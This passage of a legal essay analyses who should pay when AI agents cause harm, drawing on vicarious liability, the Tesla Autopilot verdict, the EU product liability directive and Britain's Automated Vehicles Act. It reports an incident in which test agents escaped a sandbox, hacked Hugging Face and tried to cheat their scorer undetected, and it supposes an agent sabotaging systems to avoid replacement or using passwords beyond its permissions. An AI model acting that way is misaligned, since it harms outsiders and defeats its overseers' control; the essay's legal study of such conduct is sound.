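*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) argues against applying agency law directly to software. It proposes using that law as a list of harms to avoid, then looking for engineering solutions. Many of these solutions depend on application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed sets of requests that one program will accept from another. A supplier's API can refuse an order above a certain size, however persuasive the agent is. This could prevent the bakery from ordering a thousand sacks of flour by mistake, but it wouldn't stop an agent that finds a way around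 the interface, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did when they escaped from their test environment.

Their objection is strongest against proposals that try to motivate the machine. It is much weaker against vicarious liability, which would put pressure on the company, because the company responds to money and can choose the engineering solution that works.

### Who the employer is

If a legislature decided that AI agents should count as workers for this purpose, it would still have to say whose workers they are. The bakery gives its agent the task, takes the benefit and can dismiss it. The developer trained it, can change how it behaves, and may be able to switch it off. Burrows doubted that the local trustees in his case were the right defendants, because they had no power to appoint or remove an elder. By that measure the bakery is the employer, since it decided to take the agent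 on. The developer is more like an agency that trains temporary staff and sends them out.

English law can hold more than one organisation vicariously liable for the same wrong. In the 2012 case about the abuse of boys at a Catholic residential school, both the bodies that managed the school and the religious order that supplied its teachers were liable. The same approach would let the café collect its $9,000 from either the developer or the bakery without first investigating the agent's training, which it could not afford to do. The two companies could then divide the bill. If a court put two-thirds of the blame on the training, the developer would end up paying $6,000 and the bakery $3,000, so each would have a reason to fix the part it controls.

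Vicarious liability suits households less well, because it is justified by the enterprise's profit from the work. A person who taps "Yes" to faster internet is not really running an enterprise, and he probably cannot pay for the damage either. For consumer agents, it makes more sense to treat the developer as the employer, at least when the user gave an ordinary instruction and did nothing to make the agent more dangerous.

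### Can an AI agent go on a frolic of its own?

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) divides how people work with AI into three categories. When a person controls each step, the AI is a tool, and the ordinary law of defective products and warnings applies. In joint planning, one side sets the goal or gives advice and the other works out how to act on it, so a court can borrow from the law on contractors and professional advisers. Autonomous drift begins when the agent changes its intermediate goals or starts using tools without checking with the user. Yao compares drift to an employee's frolic and also applies strict product liability to it. An incident can move from one category to another, and the agent's log should record where this happens.

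One of Yao's examples comes from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a sponsorship. He told the organisers he could not pay, and ended up spending nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao treats this as joint planning, because Heyneman chose the goal and the agent chose the means. The difficult question is whether the sponsorship was part of their common plan or a means the agent chose without consulting Heyneman.

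The scheme helps divide a loss between a user and a developer, but it works badly when the user is asleep. A sleeping user can't confirm anything, so much of what an agent does overnight could count as drift. If drift excuses the deployer as a frolic excuses an employer, the bakery again benefits from being impossible to reach. The log may also be unreliable, as some logs were in the OpenAI tests.

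An AI agent may be unable to go on a frolic of its own, because it has no life outside its deployment. The cart driver in Joel, by contrast, might have gone to see a friend, and Skelton had a quarrel with his employer. An agent that ignores an instruction in order to finish the job resembles the bus driver in Limpus, whose employer was held liable. The cases are harder when the agent's purpose is not the deployer's.

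| What happens | Characteristic of the enterprise (Bushey) | Furthering the employer's business (Morrisons) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent charges the café to buy the bakery's flour | Bakery pays | Bakery pays |
| A fraudster's email tricks the agent into charging the café | Bakery pays, because agents that read email are open to this | Bakery probably pays, as it would for a gullible clerk |
| The agent tries to avoid replacement by sabotaging the bakery's systems, and damages a customer's | Bakery probably pays | Bakery may not pay |
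| A thief copies the agent and runs it on his own computers | Bakery does not pay | Bakery does not pay |

The sabotage case shows that Morrisons is a poor model for AI, because the more thoroughly an agent turns against the company that runs it, the stronger the company's defence. That might be fair to an employer with one vengeful auditor among 100,000 staff, but it makes little sense for a developer whose training produced the hostile behaviour, or for a deployer who was paid to accept that risk.

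### Testing the two rules on the July attack

OpenAI trained the agents that broke into Hugging Face, set their task and ran them for its own purposes, so nobody disputes that it would be the employer. If a court treated the agents' conduct as a wrong, Friendly's rule would almost certainly make OpenAI pay. A company that sets tens of thousands of agents to practise hacking, with the usual filters off, should expect some of them to hack the wrong target. OpenAI could argue that Lane did his damage inside the closed-off area where his ship lay, while Hugging Face's servers were outside the test environment. But Friendly excluded damage done in a bar or on the street because a sailor is no more dangerous there than anybody else, and seven hundred cooperating agents with hacking skills are far more dangerous than ordinary internet traffic.

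Under Morrisons the result is less certain. OpenAI would say that it had authorised attacks only on targets inside the sandbox, just as Morrisons had authorised Skelton to send the data only to KPMG. Hugging Face would reply that the agents, unlike Skelton, had no vendetta. They were trying to score well on a test that OpenAI had given them and, like the bus driver, they did it in a way that had been forbidden. The best fact for OpenAI's defence is that some of the agents were trying to cheat its scorer without being detected. But a salesman who fakes his figures to please his manager is still misbehaving at work rather than pursuing a private aim. Hugging Face would probably win under this rule too.

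Vicarious liability would change what Hugging Face has to prove more than the result. Hugging Face already has a good negligence claim, but it would have to prove what OpenAI's staff saw in May and June and what they should have done about it. Under Friendly's rule, it would have to prove only that the agents were OpenAI's and what they did. OpenAI would have no reason to avoid reading its agents' logs, because not knowing what they did would not reduce what it owed.

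A company that had only rented the same agents could argue, with some justification, that it had not trained them to persist at impossible tasks and could not have found out that they would. It would still have to pay Hugging Face first, and would then want to recover the money from the developer that had supplied the agents in that condition.

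## Tesla's Autopilot verdict and the new European directive: the manufacturer's liability

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm that a defect in its product causes. A victim can sue without having bought the product, so the café may have a claim against the developer of the bakery's agent. A deployer that has compensated a victim may also be able to recover the money from the developer. But the claimant has to show that the agent was defective, not just that it did harm.

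### Three kinds of defect

Many American courts use the categories in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of the law from 1998.

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle. It is rare in software because the copies are identical, though a corrupted copy would count.
- A design defect affects every unit. The claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that its omission made the product not reasonably safe.
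- A warning defect is a lack of reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

The design test compares costs and benefits, as negligence law does, but applies to the product rather than the staff's conduct. Suppose the developer could make its purchasing agent stop whenever it finds a password that nobody has assigned to it. Across all customers, the stops would cost $20,000 a year in delayed legitimate orders and prevent ten thefts of $9,000 each. Spending $20,000 to prevent $90,000 of losses is reasonable, so a court would probably find the existing design defective. If the delays cost $2 million, the developer would probably win.

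Florida also accepts a consumer-expectation test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used in a foreseeable way. The victim doesn't have to propose a better design. This test is hard to apply to AI agents because most people have little idea how safe an agent should be, and any expectations they have may come from the developer's advertising.

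### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was steering. It limited the car to 45 miles an hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it as the car neared the T-junction where the road ended.

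The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The car did not brake or warn McGee about any of them. It drove through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

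McGee admitted that watching the road was his job, but testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for not paying attention. He often regained access by pulling over and shifting into park, then back into drive. Tesla's records captured this behaviour, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

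McGee settled with the victims, and Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla. Their lawyers argued the design was defective in three main ways. Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not built for, although the owner's manual said automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads. The car judged a driver's attention by the pressure of hands on the steering wheel instead of watching the driver's face. It also failed to warn the driver of obstacles it had detected, or to brake for them. The lawyers also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate, partly because the manual existed only on the car's touchscreen and was hard to find.

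Tesla replied that McGee alone had caused the crash. It argued that drivers of ordinary cars also drop their phones, and that some had run the same stop sign. It also said that it had told McGee to keep his hands on the wheel, and that the danger of not looking at the road was obvious.

Judge Beth Bloom sent the design and warning claims to a jury. She held that an accident can have more than one legal cause, and that the victims had enough evidence that Autopilot made drivers complacent. The evidence against Tesla was particularly strong on the use of Autopilot on unsuitable roads. American accident investigators had recommended in 2017 that carmakers confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for. General Motors already did so, and Tesla's own expert admitted that Tesla could have done the same.

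### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the blame on McGee and 33% on Tesla. According to Singleton Schreiber, the victims' law firm, the jury held Tesla responsible for allowing Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and for failing to monitor drivers adequately. It set compensation at $129 million. Tesla owed only its share of that, about $42.6 million, but the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million.

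Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups support Tesla. Their *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash and that the missing features were not industry custom. It cites a Florida statute that requires courts to judge a design by the state of the art when the product was made. The groups also warn that companies will leave out new safety technology if adding one feature exposes them to liability for not adding others.

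Their most persuasive argument is about braking. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake for things that aren't there, and the car behind may then hit it. They are much less persuasive about the road restriction, because Tesla had already decided where drivers should not use automatic steering and had the means to enforce that limit.

The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of a defect. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), from a group that often argues for business, says that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the whole judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation.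 Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million. Tesla also says the two sides agreed to such a limit before the trial, but the victims say the multiple applies to the full $129 million in compensation, which would leave the punitive award intact.

The case bears on AI agents because Tesla's design relied on an attentive human to catch the system's mistakes. If a manufacturer knows that supervisors stop paying attention, a design that depends on their attention may be defective, even when the supervisor deserves most of the blame. Anthropic found that experienced users often let its coding agent run without approving each action, which suggests the same problem. An approval step that a user can switch off with one click gives outsiders little protection, as does a lockout that ends when the driver shifts into park.

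### The European directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under a 1985 directive. Member states have until that date to write the new rules into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* reports that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by July 2026 and that twelve others had prepared drafts. Until the national law exists, a victim generally can't rely on a directive against a private company.

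Under Article 4 of the directive, software is a product. According to the preamble, this includes AI systems, as well as software that customers use over the internet, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after its release and, if the manufacturer kept control of it after the sale, the moment that control ended. A developer that can still update an AI agent still controls it. So although Tesla's 2019 car is held to 2019 standards, an agent that its developer has hosted and updated for three years would be held to the standards of the third year.

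Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the sale. Article 11 removes that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A developer whose update made the bakery's agent more likely to use stray passwords could not avoid liability by proving that the agent was safe when the bakery signed up.

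### Evidence and who pays

A claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant fails to comply, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the claimant has established a defect and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

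If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, Article 10 also says the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. According to the preamble, claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

California's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI responded to him with public material and redacted messages. A company that responded this way to a European court's disclosure order could lose the argument about whether its agent was defective. This would help small claimants most, since they can't afford a long fight over documents.

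Articles 12 and 13 let the victim collect the full amount from any manufacturer liable for the damage. The manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim by blaming a third party, though a court can reduce it for the victim's own fault. If these rules had applied to the Florida crash, Tesla would have owed $129 million instead of $42.6 million, assuming the same compensation and ignoring McGee's settlement. It could then have tried to recover McGee's share from him under national law. Similarly, a manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim by blaming a fraudster who exploits a security defect in an agent.

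The directive also forbids contracts and national laws that cap what victims can recover, so an AI developer could not limit its liability as shipowners can. Claims expire ten years after the product's release, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative instead.

### Whether American courts treat AI as a product

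American courts have traditionally treated products as physical goods. The best-known decision on AI so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia brought after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after months of talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app. The company argued that strict product liability doesn't cover software because software is not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

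In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) let most of Garcia's claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas or expressions it contained, as Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains. The judge also let Garcia sue Google, because Garcia alleged that Google had played a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. An AI developer could therefore be liable for a model that another company builds into its product.

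The distinction between design and expression should help victims of AI agents. Character Technologies could argue that a chatbot's harmful words are ideas, but an agent that logs into a café's account is not expressing anything.

*Garcia* is still weak authority. The judge had to assume the allegations were true, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed her reasoning. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early wins like this one might give false hope about how such lawsuits end. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025, making similar claims about design and warnings.

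Congress could settle the question by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill, which has not passed, would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Deployers could also be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it.

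### Is a missing fallback, stop or log a defect?

An agent that carries on when it should stop is the clearest candidate for a design defect. A safer design is usually easy to describe and often cheap to build, as with the rule about unassigned passwords. According to the directive's preamble, a court could find a product defective if it relies on an internet connection and does not stay safe when that connection fails. A delivery robot that keeps driving blind after losing its signal would fit that description.

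The bakery's agent would not, because its connection worked all night. More useful to the café is another passage in the preamble, under which a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A preamble guides judges but does not bind them as the articles do, so a claimant would still have to persuade a court that the public is entitled to expect an agent to stop at a stranger's password.

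A missing stop mechanism may be a defect without having caused the harm. If the developer had given the purchasing manager a stop button, it would have made no difference at two in the morning. OpenAI had such a control in July, but nobody knew there was a reason to use it. The victim therefore has a better claim if the missing mechanism is automatic, such as a limit that cuts off the agent's access when it tries to leave its assigned accounts. A manual stop matters if someone was watching and tried to intervene, or if the agent could ignore the command.

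A missing log rarely causes a loss, so under the American test a victim can seldom sue over it as a design defect, but it can make a real defect impossible to prove. The directive's preamble says that courts should presume a defect if a product lacks a logging function that the law requires. But the EU's AI Act requires such logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, and an agent that buys flour probably isn't one. A legislature could close this gap by requiring logs for any agent that can spend money or enter outside systems.

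### Models that the company never sells

OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that did most of the damage to Hugging Face. American product liability law applies to companies that sell or distribute a product, so it probably doesn't cover a prototype that stayed inside the company. OpenAI already sold a version of the other model in the attack, but could argue that it never supplied the unfiltered configuration it tested to anyone.

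The European directive goes further by counting a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer. It can also cover a product when its maker first uses it commercially in the EU. A German bank that built its own trading agent and ran it in Frankfurt could therefore be liable as a manufacturer. A laboratory that tests a model in California could argue that it has neither sold nor used the model in the EU. It might also argue that a safety test is not commercial activity, but that argument is less convincing for a company that tests models in order to sell them.

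This omission is serious because developers often have more capable models in their laboratories than on sale, and may test them with fewer safeguards. Negligence law still applies to those tests, and vicarious liability would too if legislatures extended it to AI agents.

### Losses that are only financial

Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage, so it doesn't cover most of what AI agents did to outsiders in 2026.

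| What a defective agent does | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Drives a delivery vehicle into a pedestrian | Yes, as personal injury |
| Deletes a family's only copy of its photographs | Yes, if the loss has a financial value or national law compensates the distress |
| Deletes a dentist's appointment records | No, because the dentist uses the data for work |
| Takes $9,000 from the café's bank account | No, because the loss is purely financial |
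| Copies a customer's private messages | No, though data protection law may apply |

Hugging Face could not use the directive, because it is a company. American law has similar limits. Courts generally reserve product liability for injury and property damage, and leave purely financial losses to contract law, but the café has no contract with the developer. It might argue that the agent took its property, but a court could easily regard $9,000 missing from a bank balance as a financial loss.

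In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, including claims by companies. It would have made it easier to obtain evidence and to prove that a defendant's fault led to what an AI system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so the café would have to rely on a country's ordinary negligence law, without the presumptions that help a pedestrian.

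A reason to exclude financial losses is that one software failure could leave thousands of businesses with claims that nobody could insure. That reason is much weaker when an agent takes money directly from one identifiable victim. A legislature could cover money taken directly and the cost of repairing systems, while excluding the lost sales of every shop that depended on those systems.

### The deployer who changes the permissions

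Suppose the developer supplies an agent that asks permission before using any new password, and the bakery turns that setting off. The developer will argue that it sold a safe product and the bakery made it dangerous. Under American law, the developer's liability depends largely on whether it could have foreseen the change. A developer that puts a switch in the settings menu can easily foresee that customers will use it. It has a better defence if the bakery's programmer rewrote the code so that the agent no longer asked.

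Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service also becomes a manufacturer. Unless other safety rules set a different threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases or alters the danger. A company that retrained an agent to ignore its restrictions would probably count as a manufacturer. The bakery would not, because the developer had foreseen the switch and provided it. Giving the agent access to every shared folder is careless use rather than a modification.

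The developer may then be the only party liable under product law for a risk that the bakery greatly increased. If a court finds that the agent was safe when sold, nobody is liable under product law. Developers can reduce their exposure in the first case by making risky settings hard to reach or leaving them out. But only the bakery can clean up its folders, so it needs to face a claim of its own, either for negligence or for the agent's actions, as an employer would for an employee's.

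### When nobody could have predicted the behaviour

Under Article 11, a developer sued as the manufacturer also has a defence if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a developer cannot rely on its own ignorance of the research. Member states can abolish this defence for particular kinds of product if this is justified in the public interest.

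A developer might argue that nobody can predict everything a learning system will do, so nobody could have discovered that its agent would charge a stranger's account. A victim could reply that this unpredictability is itself the defect, and that the developer knew about it. The outcome depends on how specifically the court describes the defect. A tendency to use this café's password after this error message was probably undiscoverable, but developers have known for years about the tendency to go beyond instructions when a task is blocked.

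The broader description is usually right, because the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not on whether anyone knew how to cure it. A developer that publishes examples of its agents escaping from tests can't plausibly claim that such behaviour was undiscoverable, even if it has no training method that reliably prevents it. Florida law is less favourable to victims, because the statute Tesla's supporters rely on also protects a maker that had no better design available. Even there, a victim could point to narrower permissions or an automatic cut-off as better designs, since neither requires solving the training problem.

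Unpredictable behaviour should count as a defect only when the developer could have contained it at reasonable cost and did not. For example, if a developer can't predict what an agent will do with passwords, the agent should be able to use only those it was given. Treating all unpredictability as a defect would make every AI agent defective, including those that are safer than the people they replace. If human clerks charge the wrong account five times in 100,000 orders and an agent does so once, it would be odd to call the agent unsafe just because nobody could have predicted its mistake.

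That rule gives developers a good reason to build in limits, but a victim has no product claim when an agent with sensible limits still causes harm. For self-driving cars, Britain has chosen to name in advance who is responsible when no human is driving.

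## Britain's Automated Vehicles Act: a statute that names who answers when no human is driving

After a crash involving a self-driving car, lawyers could argue that the person in the seat was careless, that the car was defective, or that the company running it should be liable as an employer would be. The UK Parliament has tried to settle much of this in advance. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* assigns duties to particular companies and people before a car may drive itself, and the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes an insurer pay the victim.

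### Three named roles

Under the 2024 Act, a minister may authorise a car only if it can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching it ready to step in at once. The authorisation applies to stated places and conditions, such as motorways in good weather. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Adapting road safety to autonomous vehicles* explains that the Law Commissions, Britain's law reform bodies, recommended a test under which a self-driving car may rely on a human to answer a clear and timely request to take over, but not to notice other events on the road. The Tesla in the Florida crash would have failed this test, because it relied on its driver to see that the road was ending.

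The Act then creates three roles:

- The authorised self-driving entity is the company responsible for making sure that the car keeps passing the test. It must have a good reputation and sound finances. A public register records its name, and no authorisation takes effect until it is on the register.
- The user-in-charge is a person inside the car who could take control but is letting the car drive itself.
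- The licensed operator oversees journeys with no user-in-charge, such as a robotaxi ride. It must detect problems and respond to them. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives breakdowns and keeping the vehicle roadworthy as examples of its work.

Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for the way the car drives, so the user commits no offence if the car runs a red light. The immunity doesn't cover being drunk, leaving the car somewhere illegal or failing to pay a toll. It is also an offence to let a car drive itself when it is obviously in a dangerous state.

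Under the Act, the minister can order the self-driving entity to fix a fault, compensate other road users or pay a penalty, and can suspend its authorisation. Interface incorrectly describes the manufacturer or software developer as directly liable for driving offences. An order to fix the fault is more useful than a conviction for running a red light, because one software update can correct every car of that type.

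The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to give the government false safety information or withhold information it has required. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then killed or seriously injured someone. Regulations can require a company to nominate an individual responsible for the information. If the company commits the offence, that person is guilty too unless they took all reasonable precautions. This gives them a stronger reason to speak up than the person ashore has under the ship safety code. Regulations can also require companies to collect data, so a company could not avoid liability by keeping no records.

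### When nobody answers the transition demand

A transition demand is the car's request that the user-in-charge take control within a set time. Suppose a commuter has fallen asleep while her car drives itself along a motorway towards roadworks that its authorisation doesn't cover.

1. The car asks her to take over. She must be able to perceive the demand and have enough time to prepare, but the Act does not fix a number of seconds.
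2. While the time runs, the car must keep driving safely and legally. She still has her immunity.
3. The time runs out and the car alerts her again. Her immunity now ends, even though she is asleep and has not touched the wheel.
4. The car must deal safely with her silence. The Law Commissions recommended a controlled stop in lane with hazard lights flashing, according to vLex's *The Law Commissions' Joint Report*. The Act itself does not prescribe a manoeuvre.

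If the car stops properly and a lorry runs into it, prosecutors can charge her with a driving offence, though they would still have to prove it. If the car swerves onto the hard shoulder and kills a mechanic, she keeps her immunity, because the car was supposed to stay safe if she didn't respond. To rely on the immunity, she has to produce some evidence that the car failed to do this, and prosecutors must then disprove that failure beyond reasonable doubt.

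This is a good solution to the problem of a human who can't be reached. The commuter answers for failing to respond, but the company answers for what its car does next, so it can't design a car that is safe only if she wakes up.

### The insurer pays first

Under the 2018 Act, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay compensation for deaths, injuries and most damage to other people's property. The victim doesn't have to show that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. A person who had properly handed control to the car can also claim for their injuries.

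Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist, whose injuries are worth £60,000. A court finds that she was 25% to blame because she had no lights, so the car's insurer pays her £45,000. It can then recover that sum from anyone who would have been liable to her, such as a manufacturer whose software was defective or a garage that fitted a sensor badly. If the owner had ignored an update that he knew was critical for safety, the insurer still pays the cyclist but can recover the money from him if the policy allows it.

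The government's explanatory notes to the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* give the reason for this order. When a fault in the car causes a crash, a victim without insurance might otherwise have to sue the manufacturer. The insurer is better placed to sue because it has lawyers, can compare hundreds of similar crashes, and can wait three years for a judgment, while the cyclist may need the money for this month's rent.

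To recover anything from the manufacturer, the insurer must still prove a defect or carelessness, as under the older doctrines. If it can't, motorists bear the cost through their premiums, and the manufacturer is affected only if insurers charge more to cover its cars. Recovery therefore depends heavily on evidence, but Herbert Smith Freehills' *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* criticised the 2018 Act for not covering who may record and see a car's data. The 2024 Act partly fills this gap by allowing regulations that require companies to share data with insurers.

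### What is in force in late 2026

The insurance rules have applied in England, Wales and Scotland since April 2021, as the legal scholar James Goudkamp notes. The main roles in the 2024 Act do not yet apply to any car. The minister cannot authorise one until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes that cars should drive as safely as a careful and competent human, a higher standard than that of the average driver. It leaves the rules for handing control to the user-in-charge until later.

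Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the final principles would come before it in 2027. CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), expects the whole scheme, including authorisation, to be working in the second half of 2027.

Pilot passenger services can start earlier under a separate permit scheme, which opened on 15 May 2026. The first permits will last about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* (2026). The government grants the permits, but a London service also needs consent from Transport for London, the city's transport authority.

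Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September without using the new scheme. They licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles instead (Popa, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, 2026). A licensed driver sits at the wheel, ready to intervene, and stays legally responsible for the car. At that point, no company had finished even the first stage of getting a driverless permit in London. The cars still had drivers on 1 November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

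These rides therefore do not test the new immunity or the transition demand. Nor do they test the insurer's duty to pay first, because that duty applies only when nobody needs to monitor the car. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found no convincing plan for protecting passengers who are assaulted or fall ill with no driver aboard. A licensed operator would have to handle such emergencies remotely.

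### A proposal to rank AI agents by autonomy

Interface proposes extending the British approach to AI agents with a five-level scale. An agent's level would depend on how wide its range of tasks is, whether the user or the agent decides when and how to act, and how freely it can access outside systems. At levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user would remain largely liable. Responsibility would begin to shift to developers at levels 3 and 4. At level 5, the agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement, so developers would bear most of the liability, possibly without proof of fault.

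The proposal would treat the companies that built the model and its surrounding software as a group, so a victim would not have to work out which of them made the mistake. It also suggests that insurers pay victims promptly and then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

Interface expects the scale to make developers add controls, since they would carry less liability for an agent that asks before spending money than for one that doesn't. This is plausible, but developers could also move liability back to users by adding an approval box that everyone clicks without reading. Carmakers are similarly tempted to sell a system as driver assistance and leave the driver responsible. Product liability limits that tactic, as the verdict against Tesla showed.

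### Where the comparison with cars fails

Interface accepts that cars work in a more bounded domain than agents, that no authority authorises agents before use, and that autonomy is hard to measure. The differences affect almost every part of the British scheme:

| What the scheme needs | Self-driving car | General AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| A defined task | Driving | Anything from ordering flour to writing software |
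| A defined place | Roads and conditions in the authorisation | Any system it can enter |
| A traceable owner | Number plate and public register | Perhaps only a cloud provider's address |
| An insurer | Required by law | Usually optional |
| A clear moment when the machine takes over | The driver switches the feature on | Often none |

Safety is much easier to measure when a system does a single task. The government's consultation paper cites research by the robotaxi company Waymo, which found 85% fewer serious injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. An agent that both books flights and edits databases has no comparable unit for measuring its safety. A regulator could still test one use at a time, for instance by comparing a purchasing agent with a careful and competent clerk, but approval for purchasing would be little evidence that the agent could write software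 safely.

Autonomy also changes within a single job. In the bakery's case, the purchasing manager might approve the shopping list at five in the afternoon, which looks like level 2. At two in the morning the agent decides how to get round a rejected order, which looks more like level 5. A court would blame the bakery if it rated the agent on the afternoon approval, but the developer if it rated the agent on the overnight decision. Rating every agent by the most it could do would put nearly all general agents at level 5, even those whose deployers had restricted them carefully.

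The scale could even reward carelessness, because the more folders and passwords the bakery gives its agent, the higher the agent's level and the more liability moves to the developer. Interface recognises the danger that users will think they are no longer liable, and would keep them responsible for choosing and overseeing the agent. That is sensible, but it means the level alone can't determine who pays.

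The 2024 Act divides responsibility by duty, which is a better method. The user-in-charge is immune for how the car drives itself but not for parking it badly. Similarly, a court could hold the developer liable for the agent's use of a stray password, and the bakery liable for leaving that password within reach, without assigning the agent a level.

The transition demand may suit a purchasing agent even better than a car, because the agent can wait until morning for an answer. If nobody replied, it would not place the order, and the bakery would bear the cost of having no flour. If the agent used the café's account anyway, the developer would be responsible, as a carmaker would be for a car that swerved. The rule would need to change for agents that run a power station or a hospital rota, where waiting could do more harm than acting.

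Adapting the insurance rules to AI agents would take more changes. The 2018 Act covers injury and property damage, so a version with the same wording probably wouldn't cover the café's $9,000.

The autonomy scale adds little to the Hugging Face case, because there was no outside user to shift liability from. Rules like those on safety information would have been more relevant. California alleges that OpenAI had not publicly disclosed most of its losses of control. If a regulator had required reports of every such incident, withholding one could have been a crime.

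Britain also makes it an offence to use a vehicle on the road with nobody in a position to control it and no licensed operator overseeing the journey. A similar offence for dangerous agents would need different wording, because OpenAI's staff were in a position to stop the July test but did not know they should.

For ordinary agents, the order of payment is the most valuable part of the British scheme. The café would be paid first, so it could cover its rent while the insurer, the bakery and the developer argued about the agent's level and training.

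## What each model would lead developers and deployers to do: a worked comparison

A rule that gets the café paid promptly may still leave the bakery's agent no safer. Economists judge how well a rule prevents harm by adding what everyone spends on precautions to the harm that happens anyway. Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor, argued in 1970 that accident law should minimize this total plus the cost of running the legal system. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) expresses the core of this test as a formula. If a company spends x on care, and p(x) is the resulting probability of an accident that does harm h, the best x minimizes x + p(x)h.

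### One agent and two precautions

Suppose a freight company has an AI agent that rearranges deliveries overnight. Each year there is a 2% chance that the agent will get into another firm's warehouse controls while nobody is watching and ruin $10 million of frozen food. The expected harm is therefore $200,000 a year.

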